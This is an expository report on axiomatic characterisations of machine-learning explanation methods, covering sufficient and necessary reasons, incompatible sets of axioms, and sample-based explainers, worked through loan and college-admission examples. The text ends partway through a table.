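# Axiomatic characterisation of explanation methods

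## What does it mean to state axioms for an explanation method?

An explanation method is a procedure that takes a model and one of its outputs and returns an account of why the model gave that output. A model is any function from an input, such as a loan application, to an output, such as a decision or a score. Many models, especially neural networks, are too large for a person to follow step by step, and researchers have proposed dozens of methods to explain them. The axiomatic approach, which comes from economics, is to write down properties that an explanation method should have, work out which of them a single method can have at once, and identify every method that has a chosen set of them.

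The approach responds to the practical problem that explanation methods disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial firms, 21 of whom had seen two methods explain the same prediction differently. One recalled a refused loan where a past bankruptcy contributed to the refusal according to one method and weighed against it according to another. Krishna and colleagues then compared six popular methods on four datasets. For a neural network that rated defendants' risk of reoffending from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated feature rankings for some defendants. When practitioners were shown pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of answers they either used an arbitrary rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or did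 not know what to do.

Explanation methods disagree, and so do the scores researchers use to choose between them. Many of these scores measure faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model does. A popular one, Deletion, replaces the parts of an image that a method ranks highest with some filler and records how fast the model's output falls. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) shows that the winning method depends on the filler even for a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the products. For example, one feature might have weight 3 and value 1, and another weight 1 and value 5. Setting the first to zero changes the output by 3 and setting the second to zero changes it by 5, which favours methods that rank features by weight times value. Adding the same amount of noise to each feature changes the output three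 times as much through the first, which favours methods that rank by weight alone.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that any two of three standard faithfulness scores can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Its case study concerns the notices in which US lenders must give refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal. The choice of explanation method can also reverse a comparison between models. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) measured how far the highlighted regions of chest X-rays stayed the same when three networks were trained further. InceptionV3 looked more stable than DenseNet201 with one highlighting method (an overlap of 0.777 against 0.699) but less stable with another (0.643 against 0.690).

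A score of this kind shows which method did better on certain inputs but doesn't explain the disagreement. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Explainability*, Amgoud and Ben-Naim conclude that the existing metrics are not enough to compare methods accurately, and compare them by their formal properties instead. This first requires an exact definition of a method.

### Explainers and their answers

Suppose a bank looks at three features of an applicant: income, past bankruptcy and whether someone guarantees the loan. It lends if the applicant has no past bankruptcy and has either a high income or a guarantor.

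| Applicant | Income | Bankruptcy | Guarantor | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | high | no | yes | lend |
| | high | no | no | lend |
| | low | no | yes | lend |
| Mara | low | no | no | refuse |
| Otto | high | yes | yes | refuse |
| | high | yes | no | refuse |
| | low | yes | yes | refuse |
| | low | yes | no | refuse |

A *literal* is one feature paired with one value, such as (income, low). A *partial assignment* is a set of literals that gives each feature at most one value. An *instance* is a partial assignment that gives every feature a value, so each row of the table is an instance. Three features with two values each make 8 instances and 27 partial assignments, including the empty set, because each feature can have either value or be left out.

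An *explainer* is a function that takes a question about a model and returns an explanation. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) write a question as Q = ⟨T, κ, x⟩. T fixes the features, their possible values and the possible decisions; κ is the classifier, a model that assigns one of those decisions to every instance; and x is the instance whose decision needs explaining. The explainer L answers with a set L(Q) of partial assignments. In the tiny bank example, the 27 partial assignments have 2²⁷ subsets, so an explainer has about 134 million possible answers to a single question. Nearly all of them are worthless, and axioms reduce the number allowed.

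One of the three forms an explanation can take is a sufficient reason. Suppose Mara asks why the bank refused her a loan, and an explainer returns {(income, low), (guarantor, no)}. This is a sufficient reason because anyone with a low income and no guarantor is refused, whatever their history of bankruptcy. Neither literal can be dropped, since Mara would have got the loan with either a high income or a guarantor.

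We can use the same facts to answer a different question, why the bank did *not* lend. Amgoud and Cooper give the example of an applicant with an income of $20,000 who learns that $35,000 would have been enough. Such an answer is a counterfactual, and Mara has two short ones, {(income, high)} and {(guarantor, yes)}.

An attribution method, the third kind of explainer, returns one number per feature. It needs a *baseline*, a reference input to compare with Mara. Here an output of 1 means "lend" and 0 means "refuse". Suppose the baseline is an applicant with a high income, no bankruptcy and a guarantor, who gets the loan. The output falls by 1 from that applicant to Mara, but only if income and guarantor both change. The Shapley value, a rule for dividing such joint effects, therefore gives −½ to income, 0 to bankruptcy and −½ to the guarantor. If the baseline applicant has no guarantor, the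 bank still lends, but the only difference from Mara is income, so the same rule gives (−1, 0, 0).

Two attribution vectors for the same model and input can differ without either being wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows this with the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up a model's rates of change along the straight line from a baseline to the input, gives (½, ½) from the baseline (0, 0) and (0, 1) from the baseline (1, 0). Both vectors are correct because each compares the input with a different baseline. Some of the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues measured may be similarly harmless, but a table of rank correlations is not enough to distinguish it from error.

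The answers so far are all *local*, meaning that each explains one decision about one person. A *global* explanation concerns a whole class of decisions, so its question names a class rather than an instance. For the question of why the bank refuses people, a global explainer could return two minimal reasons, {(bankruptcy, yes)} and {(income, low), (guarantor, no)}. Mara's local reason is the one that fits her, and Otto's is the other. Amgoud and Ben-Naim study global explanations because, in their view, explaining a decision about an instance generally means explaining why the classifier assigns that class.

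### What makes a property an axiom

An *axiom* is a precisely stated property that an explainer must have for every model and every question in its scope. The simplest, Success, requires the set of explanations L(Q) to be non-empty for every question Q. Non-Triviality forbids the empty partial assignment as an explanation. Feasibility requires every explanation to consist of literals from the instance itself. Equivalence requires an explainer to give the same explanations for any two instances that a classifier assigns the same decision, which makes sense for global explainers but is a strange requirement for local ones.

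An axiom must hold for every case it covers. Sarpong and Commey therefore call the claim that a method satisfies an axiom a theorem about the method, not a hypothesis about a dataset. For example, a single unanswered question refutes the claim that an explainer satisfies Success, but no number of successful trials can establish it. Once proved, the claim holds even for models that nobody has built yet. Experimental results, by contrast, depend on the data and models tested. Krishna and colleagues found that two common methods, LIME and KernelSHAP, ranked image regions almost identically on photographs, with a correlation of 0.90, but that KernelSHAP's correlation with the other methods was only 0.2 to 0.4 on news articles. Another dataset may give a different figure.

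Stating axioms also helps with the disagreement problem. If two methods explain Mara's case differently, the question of which is correct usually has no answer until we decide which properties an explanation should have. Explicit axioms let people argue about those properties directly. People may still disagree, but the argument is a better one to have, because a bank, a regulator or an applicant can have a view on a property such as Equivalence.

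Some axioms, such as Success and Feasibility, concern one answer at a time. Equivalence links the answers to two questions, so we can detect a breach only by comparing Mara's explanation with Otto's.

### Five things one can prove

One axiom can imply another. Amgoud and Cooper's Weak Validity axiom for counterfactuals requires the decision to change when the explanation's literals are written into the instance. Any explainer that satisfies it also satisfies Non-Triviality, because writing in an empty explanation would leave the decision unchanged. Researchers often keep an implied axiom on the list anyway, because some explainers satisfy only the weaker property and the list is used to tell explainers apart.

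A set of axioms is *incompatible* if no explainer satisfies all of them together. To prove incompatibility, it is enough to find one model for which no output satisfies all the axioms. The bank's classifier is such a model for Success, Non-Triviality, Feasibility and Equivalence. The bank refused both Mara and Otto, who have no literal in common. By Equivalence, they must receive the same explanations. By Feasibility, every explanation must then contain only literals that belong to both of them, so it must be empty. But Non-Triviality forbids the empty explanation, and Success requires at least one explanation. Because the axioms apply to all classifiers, this eight-instance example proves that no explainer can satisfy all four.

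A set of axioms is *compatible* if at least one explainer satisfies all of them, so a single example proves compatibility. The example need not be a useful explainer, because the proof only has to show that the axioms do not contradict one another. Amgoud and Cooper use an explainer that answers every question with only the empty explanation, which satisfies Success, Feasibility and Equivalence. Another of their explainers never returns anything. It satisfies eight of their nine axioms, all but Success, since a requirement on every explanation returned is trivially met when there are none. Amgoud and Cooper acknowledge that these two constant functions are not useful.

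Axioms are *independent* if none of them follows from the rest. To prove this, one gives, for each axiom, an explainer that violates it and satisfies the others. Among Success, Non-Triviality and Feasibility, the silent explainer violates only Success, and the one that always returns the empty explanation violates only Non-Triviality. An explainer that returns every complete instance with the same decision violates only Feasibility. Mara's explanations would then include Otto's whole application, which is not empty but does not describe her. Independence matters most for a theorem that identifies a method by its axioms, because a redundant axiom would make the method seem to need more assumptions than it does.

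Adding axioms to an incompatible set cannot make it compatible. Every finite incompatible set contains a *minimal* incompatible set, which becomes compatible if any one of its axioms is removed. The four axioms that clash over Mara and Otto form a minimal incompatible set, because for any three of them, some explainer satisfies all three. A set is compatible exactly when it contains no minimal incompatible set, so a complete list of the minimal incompatible sets is enough to determine whether any other set is compatible, without checking each one separately. Amgoud and Cooper's nine axioms have 512 subsets. Seven incompatible sets, six implications and five explainers are enough to determine which are compatible, provided one first adds to each subset the axioms that it implies.

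The list does have to be complete. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, study explainers that see only a sample of the instances. Among the sets that contain two basic axioms, they list five as the only minimal incompatible ones and five as the only maximal compatible ones, meaning that no axiom can join them without a clash. The two lists do not quite match. Consider three of their axioms:

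- Validity: return no explanation that a case in the sample contradicts.
- Completeness: return every part of the instance that no case in the sample contradicts.
- Monotonicity: keep every explanation when the sample grows.

No set on the incompatible list rules out the combination of Validity, Completeness and Monotonicity, and no set on the compatible list contains all three. The three are incompatible. If the sample holds only Mara, nothing contradicts even the empty explanation, so Completeness requires the method to include it. If an applicant who got a loan is then added, Monotonicity requires keeping the empty explanation, but Validity requires removing it. The lists agree once this combination is added to the incompatible list as its sixth set.

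The most informative result is a *characterisation theorem*, a proof that an explainer satisfies given axioms if and only if it belongs to a described family. The proof must show that every member of the family satisfies the axioms and, usually the harder part, that no other explainer does. Amgoud and colleagues prove, for example, that an explainer satisfies Feasibility and Validity exactly when everything it returns is a sufficient reason as far as the sample shows. Adding Completeness leaves a single explainer, the one that returns all such reasons. This theorem follows closely from the definitions, since Feasibility and Validity together nearly define a sufficient reason. A characterisation is more informative when the family is hard to guess from the axioms. It can then reveal explainers that nobody had thought of building, which Amgoud and colleagues count among the purposes of the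 axiomatic approach.

### Origins in voting and game theory

Kenneth Arrow applied the axiomatic approach to voting in 1951. Condorcet, Borda and others had examined the properties of particular voting procedures. Arrow, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), began with the properties and asked which procedures have them. His conditions cover every combination of preferences that voters might hold, much as axioms for explainers cover every model. Outside the simplest cases, no procedure meets them all. Lloyd Shapley obtained the opposite result in 1953 for the problem of dividing the gains from cooperation. Exactly one rule satisfies three axioms, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* lists as efficiency, symmetry and linearity. The rule gives each player what Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*,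 called the player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Attribution methods adopted this rule, with features in place of players, and also adopted the word "axiom". The word can mislead, because Arrow regarded his conditions as value judgments and not as self-evident truths. Conditions on explainers have the same standing, so a person who rejects one of them can accept the theorem and still use a method that it excludes.

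## Which axioms separate sufficient reasons from necessary ones?

A college might tell a student that it admitted her because she passed the entrance exam, or because she passed it and has high grades. The first reason is necessary if the college never admits anyone who fails the exam, and the second is sufficient if it always admits people who pass and have high grades. In 2022 Amgoud and Ben-Naim set out ten axioms for explainers and examined which ones lead to each kind of reason. Their explainers are global and answer questions about a class, such as Admit.

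### The admission example

Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, describe a classifier for college applications, which Amgoud and Ben-Naim reuse. It has four yes/no features: whether the applicant passed the entrance exam (E), is applying for the first time (F), has work experience (W) and has a high grade point average (GPA). Amgoud and Ben-Naim write it as five rules:

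- E=1, F=0: admit
- E=1, F=1, W=1: admit
- E=1, F=1, W=0, GPA=1: admit
- E=1, F=1, W=0, GPA=0: deny
- E=0: deny

An applicant must pass the exam and have at least one of a previous application, work experience or a high GPA. The college admits 7 of the 16 possible applicants.

A literal is *core* to a class if every instance of the class contains it. E=1 is the only literal core to Admit. Deny has no core literal, because the college refuses both an applicant with E=0, F=0, W=1, GPA=1 and one with E=1, F=1, W=0, GPA=0, and these two share no literal.

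A literal is *relevant* to a class if at least one instance of the class contains it and would leave the class if that feature alone changed. In Darwiche and Hirth's example, the applicant Susan passed the exam, is applying for the first time, has never worked and has a high GPA. She would be denied if her GPA were low, so GPA=1 is relevant to Admit. The relevant literals for Admit are E=1, F=0, W=1 and GPA=1, and those for Deny are the four opposites. Every core literal is also relevant, because an instance that loses a core literal cannot stay in the class.

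A sufficient reason is minimal if it stops guaranteeing the decision when any literal is removed. Deny has exactly two minimal sufficient reasons, {E=0} and {F=1, W=0, GPA=0}. The second guarantees a refusal whatever the exam result, because an applicant who passes the exam is refused if and only if she has none of the three other qualifications.

The reasons for Admit follow from the two reasons for Deny by a duality theorem. *Explaining Black-Box Classifiers* (Amgoud, 2021) shows that the minimal sufficient reasons for a class are the smallest partial assignments that contradict every minimal reason against it. With only two classes, the reasons against Admit are the reasons for Deny. Contradicting {E=0} requires E=1, and contradicting {F=1, W=0, GPA=0} requires F=0, W=1 or GPA=1. Admit therefore has three minimal sufficient reasons, {E=1, F=0}, {E=1, W=1} and {E=1, GPA=1}.

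Amgoud and Ben-Naim say that the reasons correspond to the preconditions of the rules. The numbers match, but three of the five preconditions contain unnecessary literals: F=1 in the second rule, F=1 and W=0 in the third, and E=1 in the fourth. The rules need these literals only so that each applicant falls under exactly one rule.

### The ten axioms

Below, L(c) is the set of reasons an explainer returns for class c, and [c] is the set of instances in that class. A reason r *fits* an instance I if I contains every literal of r (r ⊆ I). Core(c) and Rel(c) are the sets of core and relevant literals.

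| Purpose | Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give an answer | Success | Return at least one reason. | L(c) ≠ ∅ |
| | Explainability | Never return the empty reason. | ∅ ∉ L(c) |
| Keep each reason possible and short | Feasibility | Every reason fits some instance of the class. | ∀r ∈ L(c) ∃I ∈ [c]: r ⊆ I |
| | Irreducibility | A reason that loses any literal fits some instance outside the class. | ∀r ∈ L(c) ∀ℓ ∈ r ∃I ∉ [c]: r∖{ℓ} ⊆ I |
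| Restrict the literals | Relevance | Use only relevant literals. | ∀r ∈ L(c): r ⊆ Rel(c) |
| | Coreness | Use only core literals. | ∀r ∈ L(c): r ⊆ Core(c) |
| Leave nothing out | Representativity | Some reason fits each instance of the class. | ∀I ∈ [c] ∃r ∈ L(c): r ⊆ I |
| | Exhaustivity | Use every relevant literal somewhere. | Rel(c) ⊆ ⋃L(c) |
| | Completeness | Use every core literal somewhere. | Core(c) ⊆ ⋃L(c) |
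| Keep classes apart | Coherence | Reasons for different classes contradict each other. | c ≠ c′, r ∈ L(c), r′ ∈ L(c′) ⇒ r ∪ r′ is inconsistent |

Amgoud and Cooper call the Explainability axiom Non-Triviality. Feasibility is weaker here than for local explainers, because a reason has to fit at least one instance of the class rather than a particular person. Completeness here concerns only core literals, unlike the axiom of the same name for sample-based explainers.

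Some axioms follow from others. Representativity implies Success, since every class has at least one instance and some reason must fit that instance. Because core literals are relevant, Coreness implies Relevance and Exhaustivity implies Completeness. Amgoud and Ben-Naim also list the less obvious result that Feasibility, Representativity and Coherence together imply both Explainability and Exhaustivity.

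Coreness also implies Feasibility and Irreducibility, which are not on their list. A reason made only of core literals fits every instance of its class, so it is feasible. If we change the feature that one of its literals mentions in such an instance, the new instance lacks a core literal and so belongs to another class. It still contains the rest of the reason, so the reason is irreducible.

### Where the axioms clash

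Coreness and Exhaustivity are incompatible. The literal GPA=1 is relevant to Admit but not core to it, so Exhaustivity requires that some reason for Admit contain it, while Coreness forbids this. Anyone choosing axioms must therefore decide whether an explanation should mention everything that can affect the decision or only what is necessary for it.

Success, Explainability and Coreness are also incompatible. If an explainer satisfying all three were asked why the college refuses people, it would have to return at least one reason, by Success, and that reason could contain only literals that are core to Deny, by Coreness. Deny has no core literals, so the reason would be empty, which violates Explainability. Any two of the axioms are compatible. An explainer that returns all minimal sufficient reasons violates only Coreness, one that returns only the empty reason violates only Explainability,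 and one that returns nothing violates only Success.

This conflict also explains the earlier one over Mara and Otto, the two refused loan applicants. If an explanation must be the same for everyone in a class and consist of each person's own literals, it can contain only core literals. Feasibility for local explainers and Equivalence therefore together imply Coreness, and the rest of the proof is the same.

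### The axioms behind sufficient reasons

Amgoud and Ben-Naim define a *sufficiency explainer* as one that returns only sufficient reasons for the class and, for each instance of the class, at least one that fits it. They show that an explainer satisfies Feasibility, Representativity and Coherence exactly when it is a sufficiency explainer. This result is less obvious than the characterisations that restate a definition, because none of the three axioms is stated in terms of a guarantee.

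The proof takes an explainer that satisfies the three axioms. Suppose it returns a reason r for Admit that fits some refused applicant. By Representativity, it also returns a reason r′ for Deny that fits the same applicant. Since r and r′ both fit one applicant, they don't contradict each other, which violates Coherence. Hence r fits only admitted applicants. By Feasibility, it fits at least one of them, so it is a genuine partial assignment and guarantees admission. The second condition follows directly from Representativity, and the argument works for any number of classes.

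Conversely, every sufficiency explainer satisfies Feasibility, Representativity and Coherence. Feasibility holds because a sufficient reason is consistent, so we can extend it to a complete instance, which must belong to the class. Representativity is part of the definition. Coherence holds because if reasons for two different classes did not contradict each other, some instance would contain both and would have to belong to both classes, which is impossible. The argument requires Representativity for every possible instance, so it does not carry over to explainers that have access only to a dataset.

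The same reasoning proves the less obvious implication. The empty reason can't be sufficient for a class, because every instance would then belong to that class, and every classifier here uses at least two classes. So Explainability holds. For Exhaustivity, take a relevant literal, such as GPA=1 for Admit. The college admits Susan but would refuse an applicant who differed from her only in having a low GPA. Some returned reason fits Susan, and because it guarantees admission, it can't fit the refused applicant. The two applicants differ only in GPA, so that reason must contain GPA=1.

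All three axioms are needed:

- Without Feasibility, an explainer could add the impossible set {E=0, E=1} to every answer. It fits nobody and contradicts everything, so Representativity and Coherence would still hold.
- Without Representativity, an explainer could return {E=1} for Admit and {E=0} for Deny. These contradict each other, but passing the exam does not guarantee admission.
- Without Coherence, an explainer could return the empty reason for every class.

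The family of sufficiency explainers is large. One returns every sufficient reason, 19 for Admit and 29 for Deny. Many of these contain unnecessary conditions. For example, {E=1, F=0, GPA=1} violates Irreducibility because GPA=1 is superfluous, and {E=1, F=0, GPA=0} violates Relevance as well, because a low GPA never helps anyone get in. Another explainer returns the complete applications of all 7 admitted applicants as the reasons for Admit, which is correct but explains very little. A third returns only the minimal sufficient reasons, three for Admit and two for Deny, and satisfies every axiom except Coreness.

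### Necessity explainers

A set of literals is necessary for a class if no instance that lacks any part of it belongs to the class. Every instance of the class must then contain the whole set, so the necessary sets are exactly the subsets of Core(c), including the empty one. A *necessity explainer* returns only such sets. Amgoud and Ben-Naim study three of them:

| Explainer | Reasons for Admit | Reasons for Deny |
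|---|---|---|
| All necessary sets | ∅ and {E=1} | ∅ |
| Minimal non-empty necessary sets | {E=1} | none |
| Largest necessary set | {E=1} | ∅ |

In this table, ∅ is the empty reason, whereas "none" means that the explainer returns no reason. All three explainers satisfy Coreness, so none can satisfy both Success and Explainability. The second violates Success, and the other two violate Explainability.

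Amgoud and Ben-Naim say in their abstract that they give a set of axioms characterising this family, but none of their theorems does so. Coreness alone characterises it, since a reason is necessary exactly when all its literals are core. Amgoud and Cooper later proved that an explainer that answers questions about instances satisfies Coreness and Non-Triviality exactly when every explanation it gives is a non-empty necessary reason for the class. Both results follow almost directly from the definitions. Amgoud and Cooper treat necessary reasons for the class as one of several types of counterfactual.

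The following table shows Amgoud and Ben-Naim's results for the individual explainers. The first column covers sufficiency explainers in general, and "some" means that the axiom holds for some of them but not others.

| Axiom | Any sufficiency explainer | All sufficient | Minimal sufficient | All necessary | Minimal necessary | Largest necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
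| Explainability | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Irreducibility | some | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Feasibility | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representativity | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Relevance | some | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Coreness | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Exhaustivity | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Completeness | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
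| Coherence | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |

Only Coreness and Exhaustivity completely separate necessity explainers from sufficiency explainers. Every necessity explainer satisfies Coreness and violates Exhaustivity, and every sufficiency explainer does the reverse. Coherence also separates the five named explainers, but not the two families as a whole, because an explainer that never returns anything counts as a necessity explainer and trivially satisfies Coherence.

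The minimal necessary explainer violates Coherence even though it never returns the empty reason. The admission example can't show this because Deny gets no reasons. Suppose a college sets two exams, admits those who pass both, rejects those who fail both and interviews the rest. Passing the second exam is a minimal necessary reason for admission, and failing the first is one for rejection. Someone who fails the first and passes the second gets an interview but fits both reasons.

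Amgoud and Ben-Naim introduce Representativity so that people can use the explanations to reproduce the classifier's predictions, including those for new cases, but the table also casts doubt on whether it achieves this. The largest necessary explainer satisfies the axiom, yet its reason for Admit, {E=1}, also fits an applicant whom the college refuses, and its reason for Deny fits everyone. Representativity ensures only that every instance of the class has a reason. Reproducing the predictions also requires that no reason fits an instance of another class, which Coherence ensures.

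Despite these differences, the necessary reasons for a class can be derived from its sufficient ones. A literal is core exactly when every minimal sufficient reason contains it, and E=1 is such a literal for Admit. If a sufficient reason lacked a core literal, we could extend it to an instance without that literal. That instance would still be in the class, so the literal would not be core. Conversely, every instance of the class contains some minimal sufficient reason, so it also contains any literal that all these reasons share.

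### Does Irreducibility leave only one explainer?

According to Amgoud and Ben-Naim's Theorem 6, an explainer satisfies Irreducibility, Feasibility, Representativity and Coherence if and only if it returns all and only the minimal sufficient reasons. The paper gives no proof, and the check below, which is original to this report, shows that the theorem is false as stated.

Suppose a lender approves homeowners with a clean credit record and tenants with a guarantor. Let x=1 mean that the applicant owns a home, y=1 that the record is clean and z=1 that there is a guarantor. The lender approves exactly when (x and y) or (not x and z). Approval has three minimal sufficient reasons: {x=1, y=1}, {x=0, z=1} and {y=1, z=1}. The last is sufficient because an applicant with both a clean record and a guarantor gets the loan whether or not they own a home. Refusal also has three: {x=1, y=0}, {x=0, z=0}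 and {y=0, z=0}.

Now consider an explainer that omits {y=1, z=1} from the reasons for approval and otherwise returns all minimal sufficient reasons, for this classifier and every other. It satisfies all four axioms:

- Irreducibility: neither of the two remaining reasons can lose a literal. Owning a home, having a clean record, being a tenant and having a guarantor are each compatible with a refusal.
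- Feasibility: each of the two reasons fits an approved applicant.
- Representativity: every approved applicant either owns a home and has a clean record, or is a tenant with a guarantor.
- Coherence: both reasons contradict all three reasons for refusal. For example, {x=1, y=1} differs from {x=1, y=0} in y, from {x=0, z=0} in x and from {y=0, z=0} in y.

This explainer is not the one that Theorem 6 names, so the theorem fails. The explainer also satisfies the other five axioms besides Coreness. Success, Explainability, Exhaustivity and Completeness follow from the first four, and Relevance holds because every literal in a minimal sufficient reason is relevant. The paper's statement that only one explainer satisfies all nine axioms other than Coreness is therefore also false. Amgoud and Ben-Naim informally describe a class explanation as "the complete set of reasons", and may have had this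 in mind, but neither their formal definition nor any of the axioms requires it.

Under a corrected theorem, an explainer satisfies Irreducibility, Feasibility, Representativity and Coherence if and only if, for every class, it returns only minimal sufficient reasons and at least one of them fits each instance of the class. The proof uses the fact that the last three axioms together hold exactly for the sufficiency explainers. For such an explainer, Irreducibility means that removing any literal from a reason leaves a set that also fits an instance outside the class. Neither that set nor any subset of it is sufficient, so the reason is minimal. Conversely, removing a literal from a minimal sufficient reason leaves a set that no longer guarantees the class, so it fits some instance outside the class, as Irreducibility requires.

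Amgoud and colleagues later proved a similar result, in the weaker form, for explanations of single instances from a sample. An explainer satisfies Feasibility, Validity and Irreducibility exactly when everything it returns is a minimal reason as far as the sample shows, but it need not return all such reasons.

The original theorem does hold for classifiers like the college's, where each feature counts in only one direction. More precisely, suppose the minimal sufficient reasons for a class never use two different values of the same feature. We can extend any one of these reasons to an instance by giving every other feature a value that none of the reasons uses. No other minimal reason fits this instance, so by Representativity the explainer must return the reason we extended. The argument fails for the lender's classifier because owning a home appears in one reason for approval and not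 owning one appears in another.

Darwiche and Hirth's terms describe what the four axioms allow. They call a minimal sufficient reason for a class a prime implicant. A set of prime implicants that together account for the whole class is a cover, and any prime implicants left out of it are redundant. Their consensus rule derives the missing reason here. If x and y guarantee approval, and not-x and z also guarantee it, then y and z guarantee it whatever x is. They warn that covers can lead to incomplete explanations.

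The omission can mislead an individual. An applicant might own a home and have a clean record and a guarantor. Darwiche and Hirth call a characteristic necessary for her approval if it appears in every sufficient reason that fits her. Two reasons fit, {x=1, y=1} and {y=1, z=1}, so only the clean record is necessary. An explainer that omits {y=1, z=1} gives her only the first, so owning a home looks necessary too. She might put off selling her house for fear of losing the loan, although the lender would approve her as a tenant. The core literals of the class can still be identified correctly, because any literal shared by all reasons in a cover belongs to every instance of the class.

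We can restore uniqueness by extending Representativity from complete instances to partial assignments. Any partial assignment that guarantees the class must then contain one of the returned reasons. For example, if a file records a clean credit history and a guarantor but not whether the applicant owns a home, it still guarantees approval, so the explainer must return a reason contained in {y=1, z=1}. No proper subset of this is sufficient, so the explainer must return {y=1, z=1} itself. The same argument applies to every minimal sufficient reason. With this stronger axiom in place of Representativity, the four axioms leave only the explainer that returns all minimal sufficient reasons.

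## What is lost when explanations are computed from a sample?

The theorems about the college assume that an explainer knows the classifier's decision on every possible input. This is easy for the college, which has only 16 possible applicants. But if a model has 40 yes/no features, a reason with four literals fits 2³⁶ inputs, about 69 billion, and a single input with a different decision refutes it. Cooper and Amgoud, in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers Under Constraints* (2023), recall that testing a sufficient reason is co-NP-complete. A known exception is therefore easy to verify, but no known algorithm can rule out exceptions for every model in polynomial time. If the model is a black box that can only be queried, the only general method is to try every input that the reason fits.

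Many explainers therefore use only a sample, such as the data that trained the model. If the sample has m cases and n features, comparing a reason with every case takes at most about mn steps, whatever the model is. Finding a minimal reason takes about mn² steps. The procedure starts with the complete instance and goes through the literals in turn, removing each one if the remaining literals still fit no case with a different decision. *The Explanation Game* (2025) calls such reasons rigorous with respect to the sample. They match the reasons for the whole model if the sample contains every input.

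A reason computed from a sample may not hold for inputs outside it. Amgoud and colleagues illustrate this with a dataset that describes 101 zoo animals by 16 features and sorts them into seven classes. They assume a classifier that gets all 101 right. Giving milk is then a minimal reason for classifying the antelope as a mammal, because every animal in the data that gives milk is a mammal. Having feathers is likewise a minimal reason for classifying the crow as a bird. No animal in the data has both features, but the classifier must still assign a class to an input that does. Whichever class it assigns, at least one of the two reasons fails to guarantee its class. Even if every feature had only two values, there would be 65,536 possible inputs, of which the sample covers at most 101.

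### Ten axioms for explainers that use a sample

The question now has a fourth part, the sample D, so Q = ⟨T, κ, D, x⟩ with x in D. We write L(D, x) for the set of reasons an explainer returns for x. A *counterexample* to a reason for x is an instance that fits the reason but gets a different decision than x does.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Feasibility | Every reason is part of the instance x. |
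| Validity | No reason has a counterexample in D. |
| Success | L(D, x) is not empty. |
| Coherence | If x and x′ get different decisions, every reason for x contradicts every reason for x′. |
| Irreducibility | A reason that loses any literal has a counterexample in D. |
| Strong Irreducibility | A reason that loses any literal has a counterexample among all instances. |
| Completeness | L(D, x) contains every part of x that has no counterexample in D. |
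| Strong Completeness | L(D, x) contains every part of x that has no counterexample among all instances. |
| Monotonicity | If D ⊆ D′, then L(D, x) ⊆ L(D′, x). |
| Counter-Monotonicity | If D ⊆ D′, then L(D′, x) ⊆ L(D, x). |

Despite their names, Strong Irreducibility and Strong Completeness are weaker than Irreducibility and Completeness. Irreducibility implies Strong Irreducibility because a counterexample in the sample is also a counterexample among all instances. Completeness implies Strong Completeness, which implies Success because the complete instance x never has a counterexample.

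Feasibility, Success and Coherence imply Validity, by nearly the same argument used to characterise the sufficiency explainers for classes. If a reason for x had a counterexample y in the sample, that reason and y's own reason would not contradict each other, which would violate Coherence. Feasibility, Validity and Completeness imply Counter-Monotonicity, because enlarging the sample can only refute reasons.

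A *sample reason* for x is a part of x with no counterexample in the sample, and a *true reason* is a part of x with no counterexample at all. Every true reason is also a sample reason. *Leveraging Argumentation for Generating Robust Sample-based Explanations* (Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier, 2023) shows that every minimal true reason contains a minimal sample reason, so sampling tends to make reasons too short. Cooper and Amgoud give an example with four yes/no features, where the model outputs 1 if the first two features are both 1 or the last two are. None of the six instances in their sample has 1 for the first feature and 0 for the second. The first feature being 1 is therefore a sample reason for the output 1, although the model also requires the second to be 1.

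### Why short reasons conflict

The most important result is that Feasibility, Success, Coherence and Irreducibility are incompatible. Amgoud, Muller and Trenquier had already proved that no explainer restricted to minimal sample reasons can satisfy both Success and Coherence. A sample of three instances with three different classes is enough for a proof:

| Instance | Class | Minimal sample reasons |
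|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | A | {f₁=1} and {f₂=0, f₃=0} |
| (0, 1, 0) | B | {f₂=1} and {f₁=0, f₃=0} |
| (0, 0, 1) | C | {f₃=1} and {f₁=0, f₂=0} |

An explainer that satisfies the four axioms also satisfies Validity, so it returns only sample reasons. Irreducibility guarantees that each of these is minimal, and Success requires the explainer to return at least one of the two reasons in each row.

Suppose the explanation method returns the reason with a 1 for two of the instances, for example {f₁=1} and {f₂=1}. The input (1, 1, 0) contains both, which violates Coherence. If it instead returns the reason with two 0s for two of the instances, for example {f₂=0, f₃=0} and {f₁=0, f₃=0}, then (0, 0, 0) contains both, which also violates Coherence. So no two instances can have the same kind of reason, but there are three instances and only two kinds. Returning both reasons for an instance doesn't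 help, since every extra reason must also satisfy Coherence.

The conflict does not depend on having three classes. Consider a sample of four applicants to the bank, which lends to people who have no past bankruptcy and have either a high income or a guarantor:

| Income | Bankruptcy | Guarantor | Decision | Only minimal sample reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | no | no | lend | {(income, high)} |
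| low | no | yes | lend | {(bankruptcy, no), (guarantor, yes)} |
| low | no | no | refuse | {(income, low), (guarantor, no)} |
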